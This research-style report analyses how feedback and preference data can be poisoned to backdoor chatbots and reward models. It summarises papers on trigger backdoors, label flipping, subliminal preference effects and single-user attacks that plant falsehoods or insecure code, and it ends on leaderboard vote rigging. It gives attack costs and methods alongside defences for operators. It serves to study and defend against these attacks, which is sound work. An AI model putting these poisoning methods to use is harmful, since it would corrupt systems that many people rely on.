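Submitting 20 ratings from each of 200 accounts means rating 4,000 answers, which is tedious for one person but could be done by AI agents. Researchers have already built such raters for recommender systems. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Agent4SR, whose fake users interact with items much as people do before giving fraudulent ratings. The security company Human Security warns that AI is also making it much easier to run phone farms, which are collections of handsets that operate many accounts, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*.

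Online surveys offer better evidence on cost, because survey companies also have to distinguish real people from fake ones. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that keeps to a persona, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Each fake response cost five cents, and adding 10 to 52 of them would have flipped the predicted outcome in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

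Agents this good may still be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the survey company Prolific found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

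Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and checked their tests for AI agents on people they had met in person. Of these people, 2.4% failed, compared with 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms. Commercial AI agents with a general prompt failed every time. So did six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the tests, and typing patterns alone exposed all of them. One agent escaped detection, but its designer knew the tests and could practise against them. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey, while a human participant took 8.2 minutes and earned $1.

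If a rating cost as much as a survey response, 4,000 ratings would cost $200 with Westwood's agent and almost $25,000 with the agent that passed Zhang and colleagues' tests. The real cost is probably lower, because rating an answer takes less work and gives a detector less behaviour to examine. An attacker may also be willing to lose money, unlike someone who cheats on surveys for the fee. But at these prices, hiring a person is cheaper than using an agent that can pass good tests, so an attacker might hire people instead, and tests for AI wouldn't detect them.

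## How many bad ratings it takes to move a reward model

K, the number of bad ratings an attacker needs in the training data, was the hardest input to estimate in the cost calculation. It depends mainly on how many honest ratings cover the same answers.

To cancel a preference between two answers, an attacker needs as many false votes as the winner's margin. In the earlier example, answer A won 70 of 100 comparisons with answer B, so 40 false votes for B would tie them at 70 each and make their Bradley-Terry scores equal. If only 10 users had compared the answers and split 7 to 3, four false votes would have been enough.

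Label flipping, which reverses recorded votes, takes half as many bad votes as adding new ones, because each flip removes a vote from A and adds one to B.

| Honest votes for A and B | False votes to erase the preference | Flips to erase it | False votes to reverse it to 30–70 | Flips to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 70 and 30 | 40 | 20 | 134 | 40 |
| 700 and 300 | 400 | 200 | 1,334 | 400 |

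Four bad votes for the less popular answer turn a 7–3 preference into a tie, however large the whole dataset is. Those votes make up 0.4% of a dataset of 1,000 comparisons and 0.0004% of one with a million. An operator looking for weak spots should therefore count the honest ratings on each topic.

The arithmetic is more complicated for real reward models, because they score text instead of keeping a separate tally for each pair of answers. Suppose the choice between two software libraries comes up in ten different questions, each with ten comparisons that split 7–3. A reward model that treats the questions alike has 100 comparisons behind its preference. Four false votes on one question then lower the preferred library's share from 70% to 67% (70 of 104), but they do so for all ten questions. Forty false votes would erase the preference on all ten. If the reward model can distinguish between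 the questions, four votes may be enough to change the preference on one without affecting the others. Shared features therefore make a thinly rated topic less vulnerable to a few bad votes, but they also allow a large number of bad votes to affect related questions.

Honest ratings do little to counter an attack that uses a hidden trigger, because honest users hardly ever rate answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Many of the published experiments use triggers, and the low numbers of bad ratings they report apply to that kind of attack.

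### Experiments on reward models

The standard reference point is an experiment by Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They used a public dataset from Anthropic with about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. In some of them, Rando and Tramèr added the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. They trained reward models on the result and measured accuracy, meaning how often a model gave the higher score to the answer that people had really preferred. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2:

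| Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The 212 bad comparisons were enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer slightly more than half the time. A model with 13 billion parameters did about the same. Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points in either model, so a routine test would probably not have revealed the problem.

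Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used no trigger in *Best-of-Venom*. They wanted a chatbot to praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, whatever the user asked. They had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the target, then added pairs in which the rewritten answer won. They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset built from Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to a smaller set of annotators' judgments.

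A clean reward model trained on the Reddit data scored the rewritten answer above the original good answer 65% of the time, and poisoning raised this to 90%. On the annotators' data, the figure rose from 22% to 88%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons again barely changed. Presumably few honest comparisons involved an answer that mentioned Coca Cola for no reason, so little of the honest data counteracted the added pairs.

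### Why the chatbot may not follow

A reward model only scores answers, so a corrupted one harms users only when it changes what the chatbot writes. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but not the chatbots they trained with it using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trigger worked reliably in the chatbots only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100 examples, were poisoned. At 3%, it worked if they trained for two passes over the data instead of one, or if they poisoned only prompts about murder, in which case the effect mostly stayed on that topic.

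Several things can keep a corrupted reward model from corrupting the chatbot. A high score for an answer has no effect if the chatbot never writes that answer during reinforcement learning. The trigger also has to appear in the prompts used at this stage. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the company would reuse the attacker's prompts, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 would contain the trigger. Training also penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. If a company combines several scores, as Meta did, the corrupted score has to outweigh the others.

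Baumgärtner and colleagues' results give a rough idea of when the corruption reaches the chatbot. In each of three rounds, their 11-billion-parameter chatbot drafted 32 answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the draft that the reward model scored highest. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scored answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Attacks always succeeded when the chatbot already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its drafts before reinforcement learning. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model favoured the rewritten answer at least 82.8% of the time.

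These thresholds depend on the set-up. If drafts are independent and 5.3% of them contain the mention, a batch of 32 has an 82% chance of including at least one, while a batch of four, the number Meta used, has a 20% chance. Once the mention gets through, each round can make it more common. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for praise, almost every answer mentioned the target after three rounds.

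Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the rewritten answers into the text on which the chatbot first trained, which taught it to write them. An ordinary rater would not have this advantage. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chatbot's drafts, it picked few drafts containing the mentions until most of the drafts had them. A company can therefore limit the damage by using different data sources for the chatbot's first training and for the reward model.

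DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 22 open models on data in which 3% of the comparisons rewarded answers that mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" On average across the four terms, the trigger raised the share of answers containing the wanted term by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. An operator therefore can't assume that a poisoning rate that is safe for someone else's model is safe for its own, even if the two models are similar in size.

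The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With Llama-3-8b and Tesla, "What do you think?" raised the rate by 5.6 points and "please" by 6.7, but "SUDO" raised it by 96.6 and "energy saving mode" by 93.6. This fits the idea that honest data dilutes common cues but does little against strange ones. The effect can also spread to phrases the attacker never used. When Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts labelled 2024 and 2025, the model's helpfulness score dropped from about 63 to 27. It dropped almost as far, to 28 and 32, for prompts labelled 2026 and 2027.

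Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly with the rate. Their equations predict only a small effect at low rates, although the researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large one. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The equation predicts a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.12% at a rate of 0.5%, and 4.5% at a rate of 3%. These predictions are only a rough guide, since the equation for Trump in the same model gives a frequency above 100% at a rate of 3%.

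### Count against share

These experiments mostly report a percentage because the researchers varied the amount of poison in datasets of fixed size. The results therefore can't show whether poisoning Rando and Tramèr's chatbot took a 5% share of the data or a fixed number of examples, about 2,100. If an operator has ten million ratings, an attacker would need 500,000 bad ones in the first case and about 2,100 in the second.

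Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by also varying the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

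The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example conversations. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

Neither experiment used ratings, so 250 is not an estimate of K for a feedback channel. A poisoned document gives the model the exact text to imitate, while a rating only marks one existing answer as better or worse. The result about dilution probably carries over better, but only if the extra clean data doesn't contradict the poison. Most of the extra clean data in the fine-tuning experiment met this condition because it consisted of ordinary instructions unrelated to harmful requests or the trigger. Similarly, votes on other questions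 don't contradict four false votes on a 7–3 split.

The number of bad ratings and their share of the total can therefore both matter. Unrelated data doesn't dilute an attack much, so the number matters more than the share of the whole dataset. Honest ratings of the same answers do dilute it, so the share matters within a topic. This would also explain a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025). They found that an attacker who adds comparisons to steer a model's whole behaviour needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset, which would be because that attacker is working against all the honest ratings at once.

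There is little direct evidence from preference data. Rando and Tramèr thought that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, because two passes over data with 3% poison had less effect than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the chatbot to poisoned prompts more often. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and new ones may have more effect than repeats. Best-of-Venom is weak evidence that the number matters more. Its 3,500 poisoned pairs at a rate of 1% and its 2,000 at 4.6% had a similar effect on the reward model, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to compare them reliably.

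Sampling may be more useful against triggers than against votes on a contested topic. If a company trains on a random 5% of its ratings, only about 20 of 400 ratings with a trigger would be included, which may be too few to affect the model. On a contested topic, sampling leaves the balance of votes unchanged on average.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training for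 just as long on Michael's lists alone had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task, continuing a list, with a trigger, the name. Training on them alone ties the German habit to the task, so it doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists break that link, because they contain the task without the habit, and the name becomes the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

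L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the strength of the habit when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the strength stays at 3%.

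The experiments broadly agree with this. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. The effect doesn't depend on hidden signals in a model's own output either. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 questions from Michael answered with obsolete bird names, and it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 questions from other users, answered with current names, raised that share to 72%.

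These were small models learning to imitate text, and no ratings were involved. Something similar could happen in a feedback channel, though this is a guess by analogy. Honest ratings of ordinary coding questions might help a model learn to link an attacker's ratings to the odd phrase that only they contain. Operators who test a suspicious batch of ratings by training a small model on it should therefore also test the batch mixed with ordinary ratings of similar prompts, because a batch that looks harmless alone may still do harm in the full dataset.

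### Choosing the cheapest labels to flip

An attacker who can see the whole dataset can choose which labels to flip. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more to produce. From the comparisons that the shorter answer had won, they kept those in which a clean reward model gave the two answers similar scores, so that flipping them would do little damage to safety. They then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset. The resulting 7-billion-parameter chatbot gave a longer answer than a clean one to 73% of prompts. When they instead flipped a random selection of the comparisons that the shorter answer had won, the figure was 57%.

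Later work found that choosing which comparisons to flip reduced the number needed by much more in attacks on DPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. They trained a clean chatbot, then flipped the comparisons on which it most strongly favoured the right answer and added a trigger to the prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, a Llama 2 chatbot trained with 0.5% of comparisons flipped this way scored 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 for 4% flipped at random. With 0.5% flipped at random, it scored 2.26. After only two passes, the selected flips were weaker, at 2.09 against 2.45.

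Random flips required about 4% of the data here and about 5% in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, so this attack needed fewer flips because the attacker chose which labels to flip. The result doesn't show that DPO is eight times as easy to poison as a pipeline with a separate reward model. Choosing the labels also requires a cleanly trained version of the target model. Using a different model may not work, because the best 0.5% of labels to flip for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by only 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

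Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip far more labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, carefully selected, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. This fits the voting example, since an attacker who wants harmful answers to ordinary prompts has to outweigh all the honest ratings of those prompts.

Two recent papers ask how few flips could ever be enough. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, start from a useful fact about DPO. As in a reward model, each vote pulls with a strength equal to the probability given to the other outcome. If the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, flipping a vote from A to B removes a pull of 0.30 towards A and adds one of 0.70 towards B, a total change of 1. If the model gives A a 90% chance, the change is 0.10 + 0.90, which is again 1. The effect of a flip therefore doesn't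 depend on what the model has learned so far:

change in gradient = β × (features of A − features of B)

The gradient combines the effects of all the ratings on the model's parameters. The features are a list of numbers describing each answer, and β is a DPO setting that controls how far the chatbot can move from its frozen copy.

This reproduces the example of the 70–30 split. When the scores are equal, every vote has a strength of 0.5, so 70 votes against 30 leave a net pull of 20 towards A. Flipping a vote reduces that pull by 1, so 20 flips cancel it. Adding a false vote for B reduces it by only 0.5, so an attacker would need to add 40.

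With many different comparisons, the attacker calculates the net pull that the honest data would have on the desired model and looks for a set of flips that cancels it. If G is the size of that pull, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, though Yang and colleagues give two algorithms that find it under certain conditions. Near-duplicate comparisons make a dataset easier to attack because flipping them pushes the model in nearly the same direction. Suppose the net pull is ten times as strong as the effect of the strongest single flip. The attacker then needs at least 10 flips if they all push in the same direction, but at least 100 if they push at right angles to each other.

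The identity holds exactly when training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. A similar identity holds for reward models trained this way. When training changes the whole network, as it usually does, the effect of a flip changes during training. The attacker also has to know the data and the features. To test the mathematics, Yang and colleagues ran their algorithms on subsets of 50 and 401 comparisons from the Reddit dataset, where they had planted a solution of 7 or 10 flips. The algorithms could recover it, but the researchers did not attack a working chatbot.

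*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce the number of labels flipped in an existing attack. A reward model with fixed features depends only on certain weighted sums of the labels, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same sums and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues treat each label as a probability instead of a yes or no, which turns the search into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They also assume that training finds the best-fitting reward model.

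They applied the method to RLHFPoison's attack, which flips 5% of the comparisons, and then trained whole chatbots with DPO. The method cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It made no difference on a dataset of 3,820, which has fewer comparisons than most of the models have features. On the largest dataset, using fewer flips also weakened the attack. With 30% fewer flips, Phi-3.5-mini's answers were 27% longer than normal instead of 55%. For now, the theory is more useful for finding out which datasets are fragile than for predicting how many flips a real attack needs. Kusaka and colleagues conclude that a reward model with more features is harder to steer, as long as those features stay fixed.

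### What the numbers mean for an operator

In the earlier cost example, each account got half a poisoned rating into the training data on average. At that rate, erasing a 7–3 preference would take 8 accounts. Supplying the 212 comparisons that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model would take 424 accounts, and supplying the 2,100 or so that changed their chatbot would take about 4,250. All three figures assume the attacker can get the right comparisons in front of those accounts. Only an insider or a hacker could select labels across a stored dataset, as the attacks that need the fewest labels do.

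| Attack | Access assumed | Amount needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes on one pair (worked example) | Votes on that pair | 4 against a 7–3 split, 40 against 70–30 | Erases the preference |
| Trigger in a reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | Prompts and labels | 0.5%, or 212 comparisons | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 73.3% to 42.5% |
| Trigger in a chatbot trained with PPO (Rando and Tramèr) | The same, with the prompts reused in training | About 5%, or 2,100 comparisons; 3% for one topic | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
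| Promoting or criticising a target (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | Written answers, added to the data for both chatbot and reward model | 2,000 to 3,500 pairs, or 1% to 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks change the chatbot |
| Longer answers (Wang and colleagues) | Labels chosen from the whole dataset | 5% of labels | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Trigger in a chatbot trained with DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Prompts, labels and a clean copy of the model | 0.5% selected, against about 4% at random | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
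| General harmfulness without a trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | Labels and a clean copy of the model | 25% selected | Same effect as 50% at random |
| Inserting a name with a trigger (Fu and colleagues) | Prompts and written answers | 3% of comparisons | Name appears in under 1 to 82 percentage points more answers, depending on the model |
| Cheaper version of the longer-answers attack (Kusaka and colleagues) | The whole dataset and the model's features | 8% to 30% fewer flips on large datasets | Longer answers, sometimes by a smaller margin |
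| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Documents in the initial training text, no ratings | 250 documents at every model size tested | Gibberish when the trigger is present |
| German answers for one name (Clarke and colleagues) | Fine-tuning examples, no ratings | 5,000 examples plus 100,000 similar clean ones | German answers to 72% of prompts with the name |

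## Whether an ordinary user can change answers for everyone

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the attacker can write answers or change stored labels. An ordinary chatbot user can do neither. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues tested whether one dishonest user can still do much harm. They first published the paper in July 2025 and expanded it for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

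### How approval alone can teach a falsehood

The assumption fails because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and a user can influence what those possible answers are. The attacker writes a prompt containing a false statement and an ordinary one, and asks the model to pick one at random. Whenever the model picks the false statement, the attacker gives it a thumbs up. The rating looks legitimate because the model produced the answer, even though the attacker wrote the false statement.

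According to Hillel and colleagues, a rated example needs three properties to be effective. First, the prompt should resemble the question the attacker is targeting, so that the change carries over to other people's conversations. Second, the model should give the false answer reasonably often. Third, it should not give that answer every time.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split suits the attacker. If the model picks the false statement with probability p, a like pushes it further towards that choice with a strength of 1 − p, the probability it had given to the alternative. The false statement comes up in a share p of attempts, so the average push per attempt is:

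p × (1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is less than 0.05 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Giving the ordinary statement a thumbs down whenever it appears doubles the average push. KTO, the training method in the main experiments, also weights each rating, but the weights are all equal at the start of training.

Current commercial models can produce the mixed answers this requires. A poster by Hillel and colleagues reports that GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr-7B, the model they later trained. By the formula, all three are close to the attacker's ideal. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure covers only the first step of the attack.

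Choosing which answers to prefer can influence a model even when none of them contains anything false. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write five continuations for each of many lists of numbers. They then told a second copy of the model that it loved cats, and marked as preferred the continuation whose probability this instruction raised most. After DPO training on these choices, the first model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control. When the researchers reversed the choices, it fell by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas, and all the tests were multiple-choice. A person couldn't make these choices by eye but could with a copy of the model.

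*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect from selecting among existing comparisons. The researchers picked 25,000 comparisons from a public set of 740,000, and models trained on them became more sycophantic or more misaligned than models trained on a random selection. Only someone who controls the dataset could do this, but it suggests that a company can't rely on finding false ratings alone, because a biased selection of honest ones can also change a model.

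### What the experiments found

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot, on 2,000 rated examples. In 200 of them, the attacker had rewarded claims about the "wag", an animal the researchers invented. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset used to represent honest users' feedback. A script assembled the poisoned examples to simulate users' logs, so the experiment involved no live product.

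After training, the researchers gave the model pairs of statements about the wag, one false and one ordinary, and checked which one it assigned a higher probability to.

| What the attacker controlled | Tests in which the model preferred the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Prompt and rating | 51% |
| Prompt and rating, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% |
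| Prompt, answer and rating | 97% |

Adding the target question raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, which supports the idea that the attack works better when the attacker's prompt resembles other users' questions. The 97% result is also evidence that preference training can change more than a model's style, contrary to a common belief. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 63.2% before training to 62.9% after the strongest attack and about 60% after the others. An operator who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

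The next experiment used false financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500. The first version of the paper gives results averaged over 240 training runs for each combination of poisoned and clean data amounts. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 2,000 clean ones raised the share of false choices from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 clean examples, the same addition raised it from 32% to 73%.

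The starting points are high because Zephyr is a weak model that often prefers a false headline even before the attack. The attack therefore added 58 points in one case and 41 in the other. Hillel and colleagues conclude that clean data does little to counter the attack, but five times as much of it removed almost a third of the gain. The clean data was also unusually favourable to the attacker, because the examples came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already trained on, and were unrelated to the headlines. On a real service, many users would ask about the stock market, and some would give the false answer a thumbs down.

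The most worrying results involve code. The attacker rewarded programs that contacted a cryptocurrency exchange without checking its security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. In the latest version of the paper, the flaw appeared in 60% of the trained model's open-ended solutions. Code is probably an easier target than facts because the model would have written the request anyway and the attack only had to change one setting, whereas making the model describe a wag as a jungle animal requires changing the whole answer.

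### Preferring a false answer and giving it

Invented facts and false headlines rarely appeared when the researchers asked open-ended questions. The highest rate was 16%, which required 5,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000. The poster gives lower figures, 11% for invented facts and 8% for false headlines, even with a large amount of training data.

A multiple-choice test can exaggerate an attack's effect because it compares only two statements, while an open-ended answer could be almost anything. For example, a model might have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular true sentence and a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a false one. If training raises the false sentence's chance to two in a million, it becomes more likely than the true one, and the attack succeeds on the test. But someone who asks an open question would see the false sentence only about once in 500,000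 answers.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with DPO. They assumed the attacker had access to the dataset, and trained two models on data in which 10% of the pairs rewarded negative remarks about AI.

| Model | Preferred the planted answer in training pairs | Made negative remarks in answers to new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 98.7% | 30% |
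| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 7% |

Some of this gap may exist because the second test used new prompts. Wu and colleagues also suggest that it arises because DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another and doesn't directly make the favoured answer likely.

The appendix to *LLM Hypnosis* gives two more reasons to treat the multiple-choice results with caution. The false options came from the same pool of claims as the training examples, so the model may partly have been recognising familiar wording. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used gentler training settings, with a learning rate five times lower and three passes over the data instead of one, partly to prevent "model collapse". This suggests that the multiple-choice settings could leave a model unable to write normal answers, in which case no company would release it. TinyMMLU might not detect the damage, because it is also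 a multiple-choice test.

The open-ended tests had a reasonable standard for success. GPT-4o scored each answer for repeating the planted claim (weighted 0.7) and for subtler signs of influence (weighted 0.3), and a success required a total of at least 0.4. A suspicious tone alone could therefore never count. Even a low success rate can matter on a popular service, since a false claim that appears in 1% of answers to a question asked 100,000 times would reach people about 1,000 times.

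### How the claims changed

The later version of *LLM Hypnosis* tests more than the first, and some of its new results are weaker.

| | First version (July 2025) | Latest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | KTO only | KTO, and DPO with a much smaller effect |
| Type of test | Multiple choice | Multiple choice and open-ended answers |
| Insecure code | Preferred 53% of the time, up from 0–3% | Present in 60% of open-ended solutions |
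| Poisoned examples behind the 73% result with 10,000 clean ones | 1,000 | 100 |

The last row matters most to an operator. The latest version cites the 73% figure as evidence that 100 poisoned examples have a large effect among 10,000 clean ones. The first version gives the same figure for 1,000 poisoned examples, or about 9% of the data. 100 examples could still have a large effect, since the first version also reports success rates of 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000. But until the researchers explain the difference, 1,000 is the better-supported number. In the earlier cost example, using 1,000 instead of 100 raised the number of accounts needed from 200 to 2,000.

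The first version also understated how many poisoned ratings an attacker would need to corrupt code. It concludes that "a few hundred" are enough, but its 53% result came from a dataset of 5,000 examples, 2,000 (40%) of which were poisoned.

The abstract of the ICLR version makes broader claims than the original. It describes "persistent, system-wide changes" caused by a single user, and calls the vulnerability "not loss-specific" because it appears with both KTO and DPO. The problem isn't unique to KTO, but the effect was so much smaller with DPO that the choice of training method clearly matters, and the KTO figures may not apply to a given company's system.

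Whether a single user can change answers for everyone depends on how the company handles its data. If it trains on every rating, one person could supply 200 poisoned examples in a few evenings. If it samples 5% of ratings and its filters remove half the poisoned ones, as in the cost example, the same person would need to submit about 8,000 ratings to get 200 into training.

The attack might also be easier to spot than the results suggest. One configuration in the paper's appendix generates ten made-up details about the wag, and the script repeats entries when it needs more examples. If the main experiments worked this way, the 200 poisoned examples included many near-copies, which a company could find by checking for duplicates. An attacker could vary the wording, but the experiments don't show how much that would weaken the effect.

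### Whether this would work on a commercial chatbot

Companies do use users' ratings to train released models, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But the ratings were only one of several reward signals in that update, whereas Hillel and colleagues trained their model directly on the ratings. They also tested only one small model, without production filters, and acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop the attack.

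They also contacted major providers before publishing. No provider seems to have responded publicly by December 2026, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the work, on a commercial system or otherwise.

This attack does not work on some newer training methods. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a model learns from automatically checked rewards, such as whether a solution is correct, there are no outside preference labels to corrupt. This protects only the training stage that uses such rewards. That stage may not undo damage from another, because a program that skips the certificate check can still pass a test of whether it works.

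Other methods would give users more influence. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages, without any rating. An attacker can put much more into such a message than into a thumbs up. The researchers found that the method naturally gives less weight to irrelevant messages, but they warn that it can't by itself distinguish honest signals from hostile ones.

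*LLM Hypnosis* therefore gives companies good reason to stop relying on users' inability to write answers as a safeguard. It is much weaker evidence that one person could make ChatGPT repeat a false fact to everyone. A small bad habit in rarely used code is the more plausible danger, because it persisted in the open-ended test and few honest users would notice and object.

A provider could settle most of the remaining doubt with a controlled experiment on a model it never releases. Staff would invent several harmless facts and coding habits, then promote half of them by rating answers through the normal interface, from accounts that the filtering team doesn't know about. The provider would train two copies of its next model, one with these ratings and one without, and ask both copies open-ended questions about all the invented items. Comparing the promoted items with the others would show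 how much the ratings had changed the model's answers.

The number of ratings should vary from about 10 to several thousand, and the provider should record how many survive sampling and filtering. Without that record, a failed attack could mean that the filters worked or that the model resisted the ratings that got through. Some items should concern subjects that honest users often rate, to test how well their votes counteract the attack. Each item needs enough questions to detect a rare effect. If a false claim appeared in 1% of answers, 300 independent answers would have about a 95% chance of containing it at least once. The provider should repeat the test after the next round of training, because the triggers that Sun and colleagues planted in a coding model faded as it learned from clean data.

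Outsiders can't run this experiment properly. They could use ratings to promote a harmless invented fact on a public chatbot and look for it in later releases, but if it never appeared, they wouldn't know whether the company had trained on their ratings.

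## Vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

People who vote on a public leaderboard can watch the ranking change and may have a financial stake in it, whereas people who rate answers in an ordinary chat window can't see whether their ratings had any effect. The best-known chatbot leaderboard is Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

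A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. After the visitor picks the better answer, Arena reveals the names and selects two new models. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes to give each model a single score. It reports the scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points predicts winning about 64% of comparisons and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

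A high rank is valuable to a model's developer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a company gets and who invests in it. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, so it has a commercial reason to protect its credibility, but some of the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

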